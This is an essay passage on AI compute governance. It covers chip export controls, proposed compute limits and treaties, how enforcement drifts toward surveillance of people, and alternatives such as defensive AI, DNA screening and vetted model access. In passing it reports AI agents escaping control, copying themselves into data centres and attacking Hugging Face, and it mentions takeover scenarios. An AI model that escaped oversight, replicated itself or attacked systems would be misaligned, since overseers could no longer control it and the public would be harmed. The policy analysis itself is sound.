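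Legal sales could add far more, but they depend on a policy that has changed repeatedly. The American government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. At the speed in our examples, the 150,000 chips it approved for Tencent alone could perform 10^26 operations in 19 days. But Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

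In November the Commerce Department also restricted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. A bill in Congress would make the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China permanent. So the supply to China could shrink or grow enormously over the next few years, depending more on politics than on technology.

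The controls seem to make a difference while they are in force. A December 2026 opinion column in Hindustan Times argues that the United States has been fairly successful at holding back its best chips under the last two presidents, because it takes thousands of them to matter. The column cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation had slowed Chinese progress within weeks, though that is a very short time to judge by.

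The same column defends the earlier policy of letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad, on the grounds that it drew business away from China's own chip factories. If that is right, tighter controls now will send more money to those factories and could shorten the time that American controls matter. Once China can make enough advanced chips for itself, hardware control will require China's agreement.

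How soon that happens depends on how quickly China can replace a very complicated supply chain. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. He thinks governments can track new chips considerably more easily than those already distributed. On this evidence, the chokepoint in chip production may well outlast the protection that any particular compute threshold provides.

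### The largest systems still need data centres

There is a good case that hardware control will keep working where it matters most. If the greatest danger always comes from the newest and largest systems, it matters little that last year's models run on a gaming computer. The companies building these systems need more chips every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that, at the current rate of growth, the largest models of 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much training compute as today's.

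*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while the algorithmic improvements that all developers share raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Developers' own methods made a further difference of up to 61-fold. Someone who knew every published method but had no access to many chips would still be far behind the frontier.

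The paper also finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. That is a quarter of the 32,000-fold reduction that would bring a 10^26 model within reach of a home computer, so reductions on this scale have happened, at least below the frontier.

The largest AI systems stay in data centres because the compute used to train them keeps growing, but that growth can't continue at its present rate for ever. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year and the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, a single run will eventually need every chip in the world. After the growth slowed, the leading developers would still need vast data centres, but they would pull ahead of everyone else less quickly.

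The argument also rests on the assumption that the dangerous level of capability rises as the most advanced models improve. Christiano's takeover scenario fits this assumption because it involves very large numbers of AI systems more capable than any that exist. The assumption fails for pandemic pathogens, because once a model is good enough to help someone make one, every cheaper model with the same ability is dangerous too.

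If a danger of this second kind requires a very large model, that delays its arrival on a home computer only modestly. Each tenfold increase in the compute that the capability first requires adds ln(10)/ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The delay is 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, 1.3 years if it falls sixfold, and ten months if it falls 16-fold. A capability that first took 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times more than the model in the calculation, would reach today's home computer in about eight years at the sixfold rate, if nobody published it first.

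## At what point does hardware control become surveillance of people?

A government that keeps lowering its compute limit as algorithms improve has to regulate more and more people. If it continued long enough, it would be regulating gaming computers, and it could enforce the limit only by finding out what people do with their computers at home. Hardware control would then become the mass surveillance it was meant to replace. Whether this happens depends on how low the limits have to go and what a government does when they get there.

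### Six limits, from data centres to gaming computers

Proposals often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is any hardware with the same peak speed as an Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 operations a second.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, argues that AI chips are easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build security functions into them. He would cap the computing that goes into any one AI system at 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 operations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s. Developers would also have to report any model that uses more than 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 a second. Aguirre equates the reporting speed with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which would cost around $5 million. That comparison probably counts operations on shorter numbers, since the B200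 is not ten times as fast as the H100 at the same work. Heim's suggested registry, for owners of more than 5,000 chips, falls between Aguirre's reporting threshold and his cap.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, though the owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even when used efficiently, they would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small owner could not easily train a banned model in secret.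 Scher and colleagues say the limit of 16 H100s may have to fall, for example to eight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips. They make the proposal in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the limit would hamper a few people with interesting projects, but they think that setting it too high "means everyone dies".

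| Limit | Cost of the chips | Organisations or households above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre's speed cap, about 100,000 H100s in one system | $3 billion | 10 |
| Heim's registry, 5,000 chips | $150 million | 200 |
| Aguirre's reporting line, about 1,000 H100s | $30 million | 1,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s | $500,000 | 60,000 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 8 H100s | $240,000 | 125,000 |
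| One gaming graphics card | $2,000 | 200 million |

The costs are based on a 2025 price of about $30,000 for an H100 and a round figure for a good gaming card. The counts in the last column are much rougher, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten. They are based on Heim's 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations were using over 1,000 chips, multiplied by ten to allow for growth, and on the assumption that halving the limit doubles the number of organisations above it. The count for gaming cards is based on assumed sales of 40 million a year, a life of five years and one card per household.

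Even so, the strictest of these proposals stops far short of regulating households. A limit of eight H100s would apply to perhaps 125,000 organisations, while a limit of one gaming card would apply to perhaps 200 million households, about a tenth of the world's total. Sixty thousand organisations is not many more than the 45,000 shops that log American sales of cold medicine.

The MIRI limit could still apply to people who have never bought an AI chip. Its definition covers hardware that owners could repurpose for AI, and it limits speed and also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes in one place. Fifty-four gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed that cap, so a games studio or a large internet café might have to register. The treaty's negotiators could exempt such places, but they would then have to be sure that nobody was using them to train models.

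Counting owners also misses people who rent chips. The draft would require approval for any training run above 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the 2,800 chip-hours would cost $5,600 to $8,400. A university research group could easily spend that much. It would have to submit all its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The data might include health or bank records. Inspectors could not take copies away, but this review would be far more intrusive than counting chip-hours.

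### What it would take to enforce each limit

Aguirre says that his caps would not require "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", because checking them would involve only a handful of large companies. Regulators could measure how much computing a system used without seeing its data or the model. This is believable at the level of his caps, because a regulator overseeing ten to a thousand organisations can visit every data centre and know the operators by name.

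In an appendix, Scher and colleagues rate the tools a government could use to find chips in its own country. Their ratings show most clearly how the work changes at lower limits. The table lists the tools they consider very useful at each size and their proposed deadline for governments to find the chips.

| Size of group, in H100s | Deadline | Very useful tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite and aerial images |
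| 1,000 | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | Never | None |

**Somewhere between 1,000 and 100 chips, enforcement changes from watching buildings to investigating people.** Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so neither a satellite nor an electricity company would notice them. Honest owners would register their chips, but to find the others, police would have to pose as buyers or sellers, infiltrate smuggling networks, and search offices and workshops.

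They might have many places to search. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At 16 to a room, those would fill between 6,000 and 62,000 rooms. Alexander reassures readers that chip rules would mean more paperwork for factories and nothing like the raids of the war on drugs. That fits the top of the ladder well, but not a search for thousands of hidden rooms.

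But this would still not be mass surveillance, because the police would be following up suspicions about particular people, as they do with drugs or illegal guns. Mass surveillance would begin once the limit covered hardware that ordinary people own. Shops could log the buyers of gaming cards, much as pharmacies log the buyers of cold medicine, but the logs wouldn't show what the cards were used for. To find that out, a government would need software that reports on people's computers or inspectors who examine them, and nearly all of those computers would belong to people under no suspicion.

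How soon would the limits get there? Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If the limit keeps pace, it will fall from 16 H100s to a single H100 after

ln(16) / ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years

A limit of 1,000 H100s would take 6.3 years. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, these times shrink to 1.2 and 3 years. A stricter limit protects against more at the start but has less room left to fall.

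Even a fixed limit would apply to more people over time, because computing gets cheaper. Aguirre cites a study which found that the cost of the same performance fell by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the $500,000 worth of chips at the MIRI limit would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten, when a keen hobbyist could afford them. He concedes that his scheme would cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, possibly down to individual processors.

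### Watching researchers to avoid watching everyone

Scher and colleagues say that if algorithms keep improving, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They say monitoring those computers might be impossible and is "certainly not morally desirable", so they propose stopping the algorithms from improving.

The draft treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI systems;
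- methods for training across many sites, or for getting around the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing anything prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list, so that inspectors would notice if someone had invented a new method.

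To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on the restricted subjects or now work on closely related ones. They could also track where those researchers work and place auditors inside organisations that might be doing banned work. Penalties would have to be severe enough to deter people. A footnote suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

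This is surveillance of people by any ordinary meaning of the word, and it would start on the first day, wherever governments set the chip limit. How many people it covered would depend on whom they counted as a researcher. Scher and colleagues give several figures:

| Group | Number | Share of the world's population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People critical to building the most advanced models | Hundreds | Fewer than one in 8 million |
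| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | One in 1.6 million |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | One in 116,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | One in 8,100 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | One in several hundred or a few thousand |

They give three reasons for accepting this. First, the ordinary pace of research would force the chip limit down every year. Second, some advances are much larger than average and come with little warning. The transformer alone, by an estimate they cite, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Third, somebody might find a different way to build AI that needs far less computing power, which would make chip limits useless.

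Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills, which suggests that salaries can sometimes work as well as penalties. But nuclear scientists needed rare materials to turn their ideas into weapons, whereas AI researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

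Suppose the restrictions work fairly well and cut the rate of improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold a year. A limit of 16 H100s would then take more than ten years to fall to a single H100, instead of two and a half. In effect, a government would be watching several thousand specialists closely to put off watching hundreds of millions of households for another eight years. Someone who expects a catastrophe without such limits could reasonably think this is worthwhile.

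Watching a limited group of people works less well if important discoveries come from outside that group. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware". To be confident of catching those few, a government would have to extend surveillance down the table towards the millions of people with basic knowledge. The level of expertise at which a research ban requires watching someone would therefore fall over time too.

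The ban also assumes that people do the research. If a model can do much of it, a regulator has to know what people ask the model to do. The draft mostly avoids this problem by exempting the use of existing models, on the judgement that, as of August 2025, running them would not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive than controls on training. If Christiano is right to fear that AI systems will soon speed up the development of their successors, the exemption may not last.

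They respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance. This shows that monitoring researchers is feasible, but it will do little to reassure people who think there is already too much surveillance.

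### Paying people to inform

A government also learns about people when it pays others to report them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would do this for chip smuggling. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected.

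The bill, introduced by Senator Mike Rounds, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security 120 days to set up a secure website where people could report violations. The bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days during the investigation. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported violations. Rounds's office said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

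In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, the authorities also pay informants to help enforce the ban on ordinary materials. In both cases, the state pays people to reveal what others are hiding, because it can't observe this directly.

The two schemes are otherwise mostly different. In Bostrom's story, anyone with glass, metal and a battery is a possible suspect, so the informants would be neighbours, friends and relatives. The Senate bill covers illegal exports of expensive goods, which employees of the companies involved are best placed to report. It also pays informants only from fines the government has collected, so they have far more to gain from reporting a large company than a private person.

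Informants are most useful against large operations. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden data centre has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 technicians, suppliers and managers know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. If five people know about 17 chips in a workshop, the chance is 5 per cent. A government that lowered its limit would therefore get less help from employees and would be tempted to seek it from neighbours and family.

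The MIRI draft would go further than the Senate bill by protecting anyone with evidence of a violation, including suppliers, researchers and officials, and by offering asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders present reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. They leave cash rewards optional because these might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. If the chip limit fell to what people have at home, an appeal to duty could lead to the kind of informing in Bostrom's story more easily than a share of fines would, because a share of fines mainly rewards reports about rich companies.

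### Does controlling AI end in controlling all computers?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, opposed this approach early on. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive. He says they would concentrate power unsustainably and might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. He wants a balance between defending society and empowering it to defend itself, with openness and wide consultation.

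His objection is mainly about who holds power. Combined with the falling cost of capability, it leads to an argument that control of AI development ends in control of computing generally:

1. A government decides that nobody without permission may build an AI system with some dangerous capability.
2. The computing needed to build one keeps falling.
3. The government lowers its limit to match.
4. Eventually the limit reaches computers that ordinary people own.
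5. The government can enforce a limit on those computers only by monitoring how people use them.

Each step follows fairly naturally from the one before, but none is inevitable. The research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to block step 2. A government could also refuse to take step 3. It could set a high limit that affects only very large companies, revise it on a schedule, and drop it once it is no longer useful. Hardware control would then be temporary, and nobody would inspect home computers.

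There are some encouraging precedents for governments dropping such controls. The United States restricted the export of encryption as if it were a weapon, then relaxed the rules in 1996. Between 1996 and 2002, it repeatedly raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, because ordinary machines kept passing the old limits. More recently, it dropped the 2023 executive order on AI and the export control on model weights.

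By contrast, Congress kept tightening the controls on cold medicine, and the customer logs remained even after auditors found that electronic tracking had not reduced laboratory incidents. One likely reason for the difference is that export limits cost companies sales, so the companies lobbied against them. The medicine rules only delayed each customer by a minute or two at the counter, too little to campaign against. Chip rules that affect only large companies should therefore be fairly easy to drop, but they might be harder to remove once they spread to small owners and hobbyists.

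The United States has relaxed export limits before, but none of them was the main protection against a catastrophe that was still possible. If a government removed a chip limit because home computers had become powerful enough to train a dangerous model, it would be admitting that anyone could now have such a model. Officials would find that very hard to do just after an attack or a serious accident. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares' view of the stakes would also never have a good reason to stop lowering the limit, because even a small remaining risk would be a risk of losing everything.

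The proposals make controls easier to tighten than to drop. An appendix to Aguirre's essay, Keep the Future Human, would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that was safe, for example because developers could prove their systems safe. The MIRI draft has no expiry date. If delay would be a security risk, the head of its technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days, and such an emergency would nearly always be a reason to lower it. Either the United States or China could then veto a proposal to raise it again.

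To make a credible promise that it would stop lowering the limit, a government could write a floor into the law. Officials could then not apply the rules to fewer than, for example, 1,000 H100-equivalents without new legislation. A right-to-compute law that protected home computers would have a similar effect. But suppose the limit began at 100,000 H100s and fell in step with the computing a dangerous capability required. It would reach the floor after 4.2 years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or after two years if it fell tenfold. From then on, people could build a system with that capability using fewer chips than the law covered, and officials would need new legislation to regulate them.

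## What could governments rely on once chips no longer limit access?

Suppose a chip limit is already as low as the law allows, and people can now train or download a dangerous model without breaking any hardware rule. A government would still have several ways to prevent a catastrophe, most of which do not require watching everybody.

| Approach | What it could stop | Whom it watches | What it assumes |
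| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence with better AI | Hacking, and other attacks that a better model can block | Users of the protected systems, or everyone online if the AI guards the whole internet | Defenders keep better models, or run many more copies |
| Resilience | Damage that people know how to prevent or repair | Almost nobody | Enough time and money before the capability spreads |
| Control of later physical steps | Attacks that need special materials, such as pathogens | Buyers of those materials | Attackers cannot get around the suppliers |
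| Vetted access | Misuse of models that companies host | Customers who want the dangerous functions | No equally good model is public |
| Preventive policing | Attacks that show in what people do | Everyone | Very high reliability in every country |

### Using better AI to guard against worse AI

Sastry and colleagues want chip rules to exempt consumer hardware, and they accept that many risky capabilities will therefore eventually be available on "ungovernable" compute. They conclude that society will have to use the more powerful compute it can still govern to develop defences against those risks. Large developers usually reach each capability first, so they can use it to help defenders while attackers still have weaker models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of companies that offer automatic tools to detect and block hacking by less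 capable models.

This works only while the defenders have a useful lead. A lead no longer helps in reading handwritten digits, for example, because programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and a developer with a thousand times more compute now has almost nothing to gain. If finding software flaws had a similar ceiling, attackers with old models would eventually find the same flaws as defenders with new ones.

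The defenders would still have more computers. By the earlier figures for a 70-billion-parameter model, a million AI chips can run 57 million copies at once, while a strong home computer can run about 14. Having about four million defending copies for every attacking one would greatly help in searching software for flaws, because that work is easy to divide. It would help much less against a poison or a pathogen. According to the same paper, even a very good model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker model.

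In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that monitor everything on the internet and step in when someone starts using a model to do serious harm. The government's best model would have to be far better than any it faced. The episode's introduction says that Heim and Wiblin both thought only an approach of this kind could last, and that both found it more terrifying than reassuring. The opposing AI systems would act within microseconds, so people could not follow events, let alone approve each decision.

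Sentinels of this kind would also be a form of mass surveillance, monitoring network traffic instead of footage from Bostrom's neck-worn cameras. They would still miss a good deal, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home without an internet connection sends no traffic to inspect. A sentinel might detect him when he tried to break into a network, but not while he was designing a pathogen.

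A narrower version is much less intrusive. A hospital can have an AI system test its software and guard its network, and the system watches only the hospital's computers and the people who connect to them. Both versions rely on the defending AI to do what its owner wants. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to worry about giving an AI system standing permission to fight other AI systems faster than anyone can supervise.

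Heim was less gloomy than Wiblin. He stressed that they were speculating and that the defence might be more manual. He also compared dangerous models to guns, which many people can buy but few want to use for terrible things.

He expected data centres to notice an AI system that broke in and tried to run copies of itself. Most of them use at least 80 per cent of their capacity, he said, so the intruder would push out a customer's work and the customer would ask what had happened. People noticed cryptocurrency-mining malware on their computers for the same reason, so some of its makers limited it to a fifth of the processor. OpenAI's agents, however, ran on computers the company had set aside for them, so no customer was missing any work, and nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning sign and the shutdown.

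### Preparing before a capability spreads

Some defences need only a head start. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this head start an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because they cannot expect to hold back the spread of capabilities indefinitely. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that chip controls may influence when people get a capability and who gets it first, but not whether it spreads.

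*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible preparations by when they take effect. Some make harmful use less likely, some stop it from causing damage, and some limit or repair the damage afterwards. For an AI-assisted attack on a hospital's computers, the three kinds might be tougher penalties for selling hacking tools, a programme to find and fix flaws, and paper copies of patients' records.

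Buterin's version is defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software, air filtering and vaccines, and he prefers ones that do not put a central authority in charge. Bostrom had earlier proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called "differential technological development". His examples include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better air filters.

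Nielsen points out that neither has solved the problem of incentives. Cleaner air in an office also protects visitors, who pay nothing for it, so the owner has too little reason to install good filters. Nielsen favours new financial instruments that reward this kind of public benefit. He also raises the possibility of taxing AI companies for the harm their models do, including models they have published.

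Resilience intrudes on people less than any of the other approaches. An air filter, for example, protects people without collecting data about them. But building resilience in time is difficult.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model that can find serious flaws in common programs, keeps it private, and lets the makers of those programs use it. They need a month to write the fixes. After that, half of the machines that still have the flaws get the fixes each month. Some equipment, such as hospital scanners and factory controllers, gets updates much less often, so assume the number of these machines with flaws halves every six months instead. An open-weight model with the same ability appears after either four or seven months, roughly how far open-weight models have recently lagged in hacking.

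| Machines | Still open to attack after four months | Still open to attack after seven months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quickly updated | 12.5 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| Slowly updated | 71 per cent | 50 per cent |

The update rates are illustrative, but they show that extra time helps most where owners already update quickly. The slowly updated machines would need a buffer of about 41 months for only 1 per cent to remain vulnerable. A government trying to protect its hospitals would probably do better to pay for new equipment than to delay the open-weight model by another three months.

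Even 1.6 per cent of machines left open to attack can be too many, because an intruder may need only one. An organisation with 1,000 quickly updated machines would still have about 16 open after seven months.

Fixes also help attackers, as GLM-5.3 showed by turning Firefox fixes into attacks. A model too weak to find a flaw may therefore be able to exploit it once a fix shows where to look. For these flaws, protection depends on how quickly owners install the update, rather than on the buffer of months before a better open-weight model arrives.

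Some of Bostrom's critics argue that if every dangerous technology has a countermeasure, faster progress in all fields makes it more likely that the countermeasure will arrive in time. But a countermeasure has to be deployed as well as invented. Defenders may have to install it nearly everywhere and keep it working, while an attacker has to use the dangerous technology only once.

There may be no buffer for some dangers. Developers do not always discover what a model can do before they release it, so the public can get a capability before anyone has started to prepare. Small specialised models are also a problem because they can take little computation to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* puts the training of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, at 10^20 operations, about a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 needed. The home computer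 from the earlier examples could perform that many in 12 days. AlphaFold is valuable to medicine, but a similar model that predicted how viral proteins interact with the body could help someone make a weapon. A chip limit would not prevent anyone from training such a model, and large developers would not necessarily have it first.

### Controlling what an attacker has to buy

Governments could control the means of causing harm instead of the chips. A model can help design a pathogen, but making it still takes DNA, equipment and a place to work. A government can control access to these regardless of which model was used or what computer it ran on. The screening that some DNA suppliers already do is a precedent.

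Controls at this stage affect people who order DNA, most of whom work in laboratories, and do not require the authorities to know what anyone asks a model at home.

A single careless supplier can be enough to defeat the screening of DNA orders. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who tries ten suppliers at random has about a 65 per cent chance of reaching at least one that does not (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). An attacker who researches suppliers first will not have to rely on chance. A government would therefore have to require every supplier to screen orders, get other countries to do the same, and regulate the machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

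AI may also make screening less reliable. Someone might use a model to redesign a toxin so that it still works but no longer resembles anything on the suppliers' lists of dangerous sequences. Suppliers would then need good models of their own to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, so even this physical control would depend partly on defenders having better AI.

Other attacks involve no suspicious purchase. Someone who hacks a power grid needs a computer and an internet connection, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control might not have to buy anything. For these attacks, the useful physical measures are at the target. For example, a power company can keep manual controls or disconnect its safety equipment from the internet.

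### Checking who may use a dangerous model

A company that hosts its own model can give a dangerous function to some customers and refuse it to others. AI companies already practise this kind of vetted access.

In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for hacking ability under its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions, and OpenAI says it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. In 2025, the company had already begun to ask for a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models in their own software.

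Private companies already screen individuals to decide who may use a dangerous capability. They can do this more accurately than a police force could screen a population, because their applicants have asked for something unusual and can be expected to explain why. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a model's full hacking functions and ten of them are criminals. If the checks reject 90 per cent of the criminals and 5 per cent of the honest applicants, one criminal gets in and about 500 honest people are turned away. A system that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the world's population would flag 405 million people. Wrongly rejecting an applicant also does less harm, because the applicant only loses a tool, while a person the police wrongly suspect may lose their freedom.

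If checks on users let one criminal through along with thousands of security specialists, the risk may be tolerable for a model's hacking functions, because the specialists use the same functions to find and fix flaws. It would not be tolerable if the model could help one person start a pandemic. Criminals can also steal or buy the account of somebody who has passed the checks.

To make good use of the adaptation buffer, a company needs to admit many defenders quickly, because every hospital and power company will face the open-weight version within months. But each new user is another chance for the capability to reach the wrong person. The company also decides who counts as a defender. A security researcher in a poor or sanctioned country may not get access, even though the hospitals there will face the same attacks. Applicants the company rejects may have nobody to appeal to, whereas they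 could usually challenge a government's refusal of a licence in court.

Vetted access stops working once an equally good model becomes public, so it can use the buffer but not replace it. It also addresses only danger that comes from users, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### Could surveillance reveal only what a rule requires?

Some dangers may remain that a government could prevent only by watching people. Officials might not need to see everything a surveillance system collected. Bostrom uses the term "structured transparency" for a design in which decision-makers receive only the information they legitimately need.

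Cryptographers have shown how this can work with phone records. Suppose a burglar strikes three times in a city with a million phones, and 20,000 phones are near each burglary. If the police obtain lists of the phones near all three burglaries, they learn the whereabouts of nearly 59,000 people. A computer can instead compare the lists while they are encrypted and reveal only the phones on all three. If the other phones were there by chance, that would expose about eight innocent people (1,000,000 × 0.02^3 = 8) along with the burglar.

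AI chip inspectors might need to learn even less if developers can one day prove that they followed a rule without revealing their data. Sastry and colleagues compare such checks to the "information barriers" of nuclear arms control, which let inspectors verify certain facts about a warhead while its owner keeps other details secret.

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks and still leave people at least as free as they are today. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong safeguards, including mathematical proofs where possible. Agencies have designed most existing systems with little outside oversight, and Nielsen finds this encouraging because it means many obvious improvements remain untried.

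He is also surprised at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen. This is weak evidence that anything like Bostrom's Panopticon would do as little harm, because these organisations operate in a country with courts, elections and a free press, and Apple's customers can buy a different phone. Chinese authorities have used similar technology in Xinjiang with far worse results.

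All of these methods need a rule that software can apply. Software can find which phones were near all three burglaries or check whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations, but there is no such rule for whether a person is preparing a massacre. For a known danger, officials might be able to write something precise, such as a search for people who have bought a particular combination of DNA and equipment. But Bostrom wants protection against technologies that nobody has thought of yet, and a system for that would have to record nearly everything and keep the recordings until somebody knew what to look for. Encryption could limit who sees the recordings, but they would still exist, and a later government could change the rule.

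### Objections to the step from vulnerability to surveillance

Bostrom's critics argue that very few people want to destroy civilisation, and that those who do may not be good at it. Many terrorists want something else, such as territory or the release of prisoners, so governments can negotiate with them. People have had the means to do terrible things for some time, and the worst has not happened. This suggests that Bostrom's estimate of one person in a million could be too high, or that only a small share of those people could carry out an attack. If the share were one in a hundred, 81 of the 8,100 could still do so.

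Eighty-one is still too many if a single success could cause a catastrophe. Past experience is also less reassuring with AI, because a model could give would-be attackers the skill they have lacked.

Other critics say that targeted defences would be enough. Good vaccines and protective masks could stop an engineered pandemic without any cameras. A pathogen is not a Type-1 vulnerability if masks and vaccines reliably prevent the devastation, so this argument does not refute what Bostrom says about such vulnerabilities. But it does make them less likely to exist, which weakens his case for surveillance, because he says the strength of that case is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Nielsen makes a related point about fire, which is much easier to deal with in a society that has fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws. He takes the hypothesis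 seriously and suspects there are ways out other than Bostrom's, though he does not yet know which is most promising.

Bostrom's argument would face a bigger problem if surveillance increased the danger. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance creates more enemies, who then seem to justify more surveillance.

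His main illustration is fictional, and he does not estimate the size of the effect, but a simple formula shows when it would matter. If surveillance stops a share *e* of attackers and multiplies their number by *m*, the number who get through is

8,100 × *m* × (1 − *e*)

If surveillance doubles the number of attackers but stops 99 per cent of them, 162 get through. That is twice as many as with no radicalisation, but far fewer than the 8,100 who would get through without surveillance. If it stops only half of them, 8,100 still get through and the surveillance has achieved nothing. Radicalisation would therefore be most harmful while a government was still building the system, when people already resented it but it still missed many attackers.

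Ćirković would add to Bostrom's proposals by working against totalitarian movements, trying to deradicalise people, and mapping which technologies depend on which others. Researchers could use the map to identify what Bostrom calls "black balls", technologies that would by default destroy civilisation, and avoid developing them. Ćirković says a mechanic doesn't need to know every part of a car, only which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

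A good map of undiscovered weapons would also help anyone who wanted to build them. Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what are now the leading AI companies. A government would have to keep the most valuable parts of the map secret, which would be about as difficult as keeping Szilard's discovery secret in Bostrom's story.

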